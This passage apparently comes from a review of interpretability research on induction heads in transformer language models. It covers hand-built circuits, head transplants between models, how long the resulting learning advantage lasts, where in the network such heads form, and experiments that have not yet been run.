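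The third part depends on the model's rotary position encoding, which rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and the key are both constant vectors, their match depends only on the distance Δ between them. The researchers set the weights so that the attention logit is approximately

f(Δ) − f(2), where f(Δ) = Σ Aₚ · cos(θₚ · (Δ − 1)).

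Here θₚ is the speed at which pair p rotates and Aₚ is its strength. The function f is largest at Δ = 1, where every cosine equals 1. Because the cosine is symmetric, f(0) equals f(2). The logit is therefore positive for the previous token, zero for the current token and the one two positions back, and negative for all tokens further back.

Before any training, the four induction heads had prefix-matching scores between 0.74 and 0.81. After 30 million words, the hand-built model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The circuit lowered loss by about 0.23 nats relative to the random start and recovered 102 percent of the donor's advantage, which is within run-to-run variation of 100 percent.

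The induction circuit worked in a model with random embeddings that had not been trained on any text, so it could not have relied on corpus bigrams. This is the clearest evidence that induction does not need the stages that usually come before it. The n-gram stages may still help gradient descent find the circuit in ordinary training.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a related transplant involving a later skill. For a period in training, the model does worse than chance because it promotes a name that has already been repeated. A head that suppresses the repeated name becomes strong only later. When the researchers put this head's mature weights into a checkpoint from this period, the model's preference reversed on many prompts. The rest of the early network could evidently already use the head, so the delay came largely from the time the head took to learn. Other components also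 contributed to the full recovery.

### How long the head start lasts

Installing an induction circuit saved the model the time it would have spent forming one, but Fittschen and colleagues detected no lasting benefit. After 100 million words of the second phase, the English donor's perplexity was about 3 percent lower than that of a random start. After 300 million words it was 32.9 against 33.2, a difference within the variation between runs. The bracket donor, which had passed on no induction circuit, then had a lower perplexity than both, at 32.2. The team followed only the full donors for this long, and tested the transplanted and hand-built circuits only at 30 million words.

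An early start can also hurt later learning. English, German and Turkish donors trained on only 1 million words made perplexity 24 to 51 percent worse after 10 and 30 million words of the second phase. The researchers don't know why this happened.

### Where the heads form

The same experiments show that the architecture does little to determine which heads become induction heads. Fittschen and colleagues trained one set of random layers three times, with different embeddings, tokenizers and orderings of the text. Twelve of the model's 144 heads became induction heads in at least one run, and none did so in more than one. The runs shared no previous-token heads either. When the layers came from the English donor, four heads became induction heads in at least one run, and three of them did so in every run. Those three had also been induction heads in the donor. The hand-built circuit likewise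 fixed the positions of the heads.

Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer containing previous-token heads from their standard model at step 5,000 and fed it into the same model's later layers as they were before training. The highest prefix-matching score among the heads in those untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were among the top five at the end of training. Some heads therefore start with a slight tendency towards prefix matching and end up among the strongest at it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Fittschen and colleagues, but the two are compatible if the tendency depends on the embeddings as well as the layers, because Şahin and colleagues kept the original embeddings and Fittschen and colleagues replaced them.

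A head's function in one model therefore does not indicate the function of the head at the same position in another model, unless the models share an ancestor. For example, Kapl and colleagues deepened networks by copying blocks of four layers, and in these networks strong induction heads recur at the same position within layers that are a multiple of four apart.

### Measurements that are still missing

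No experiment has yet suppressed induction almost completely and also tested later abilities. HAPAX models were evaluated on the few-shot tests but kept some induction. The reweighted models had almost none, but with two layers and 3 million parameters they were too small for such tests to be informative. Applying the reweighting to a model with a billion parameters would address this gap. Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, so it is unknown whether a model that starts with a working circuit also learns few-shot tasks sooner. Running Şahin and colleagues' 34 tasks on a larger version of the hand-built model would test this.

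None of these studies compared its altered models with corpus n-gram tables during training, so nobody knows whether a model with a ready-made induction circuit still passes through the unigram and bigram stages, or does so faster. The studies also didn't block the n-gram stages to test whether the induction circuit would form without them.
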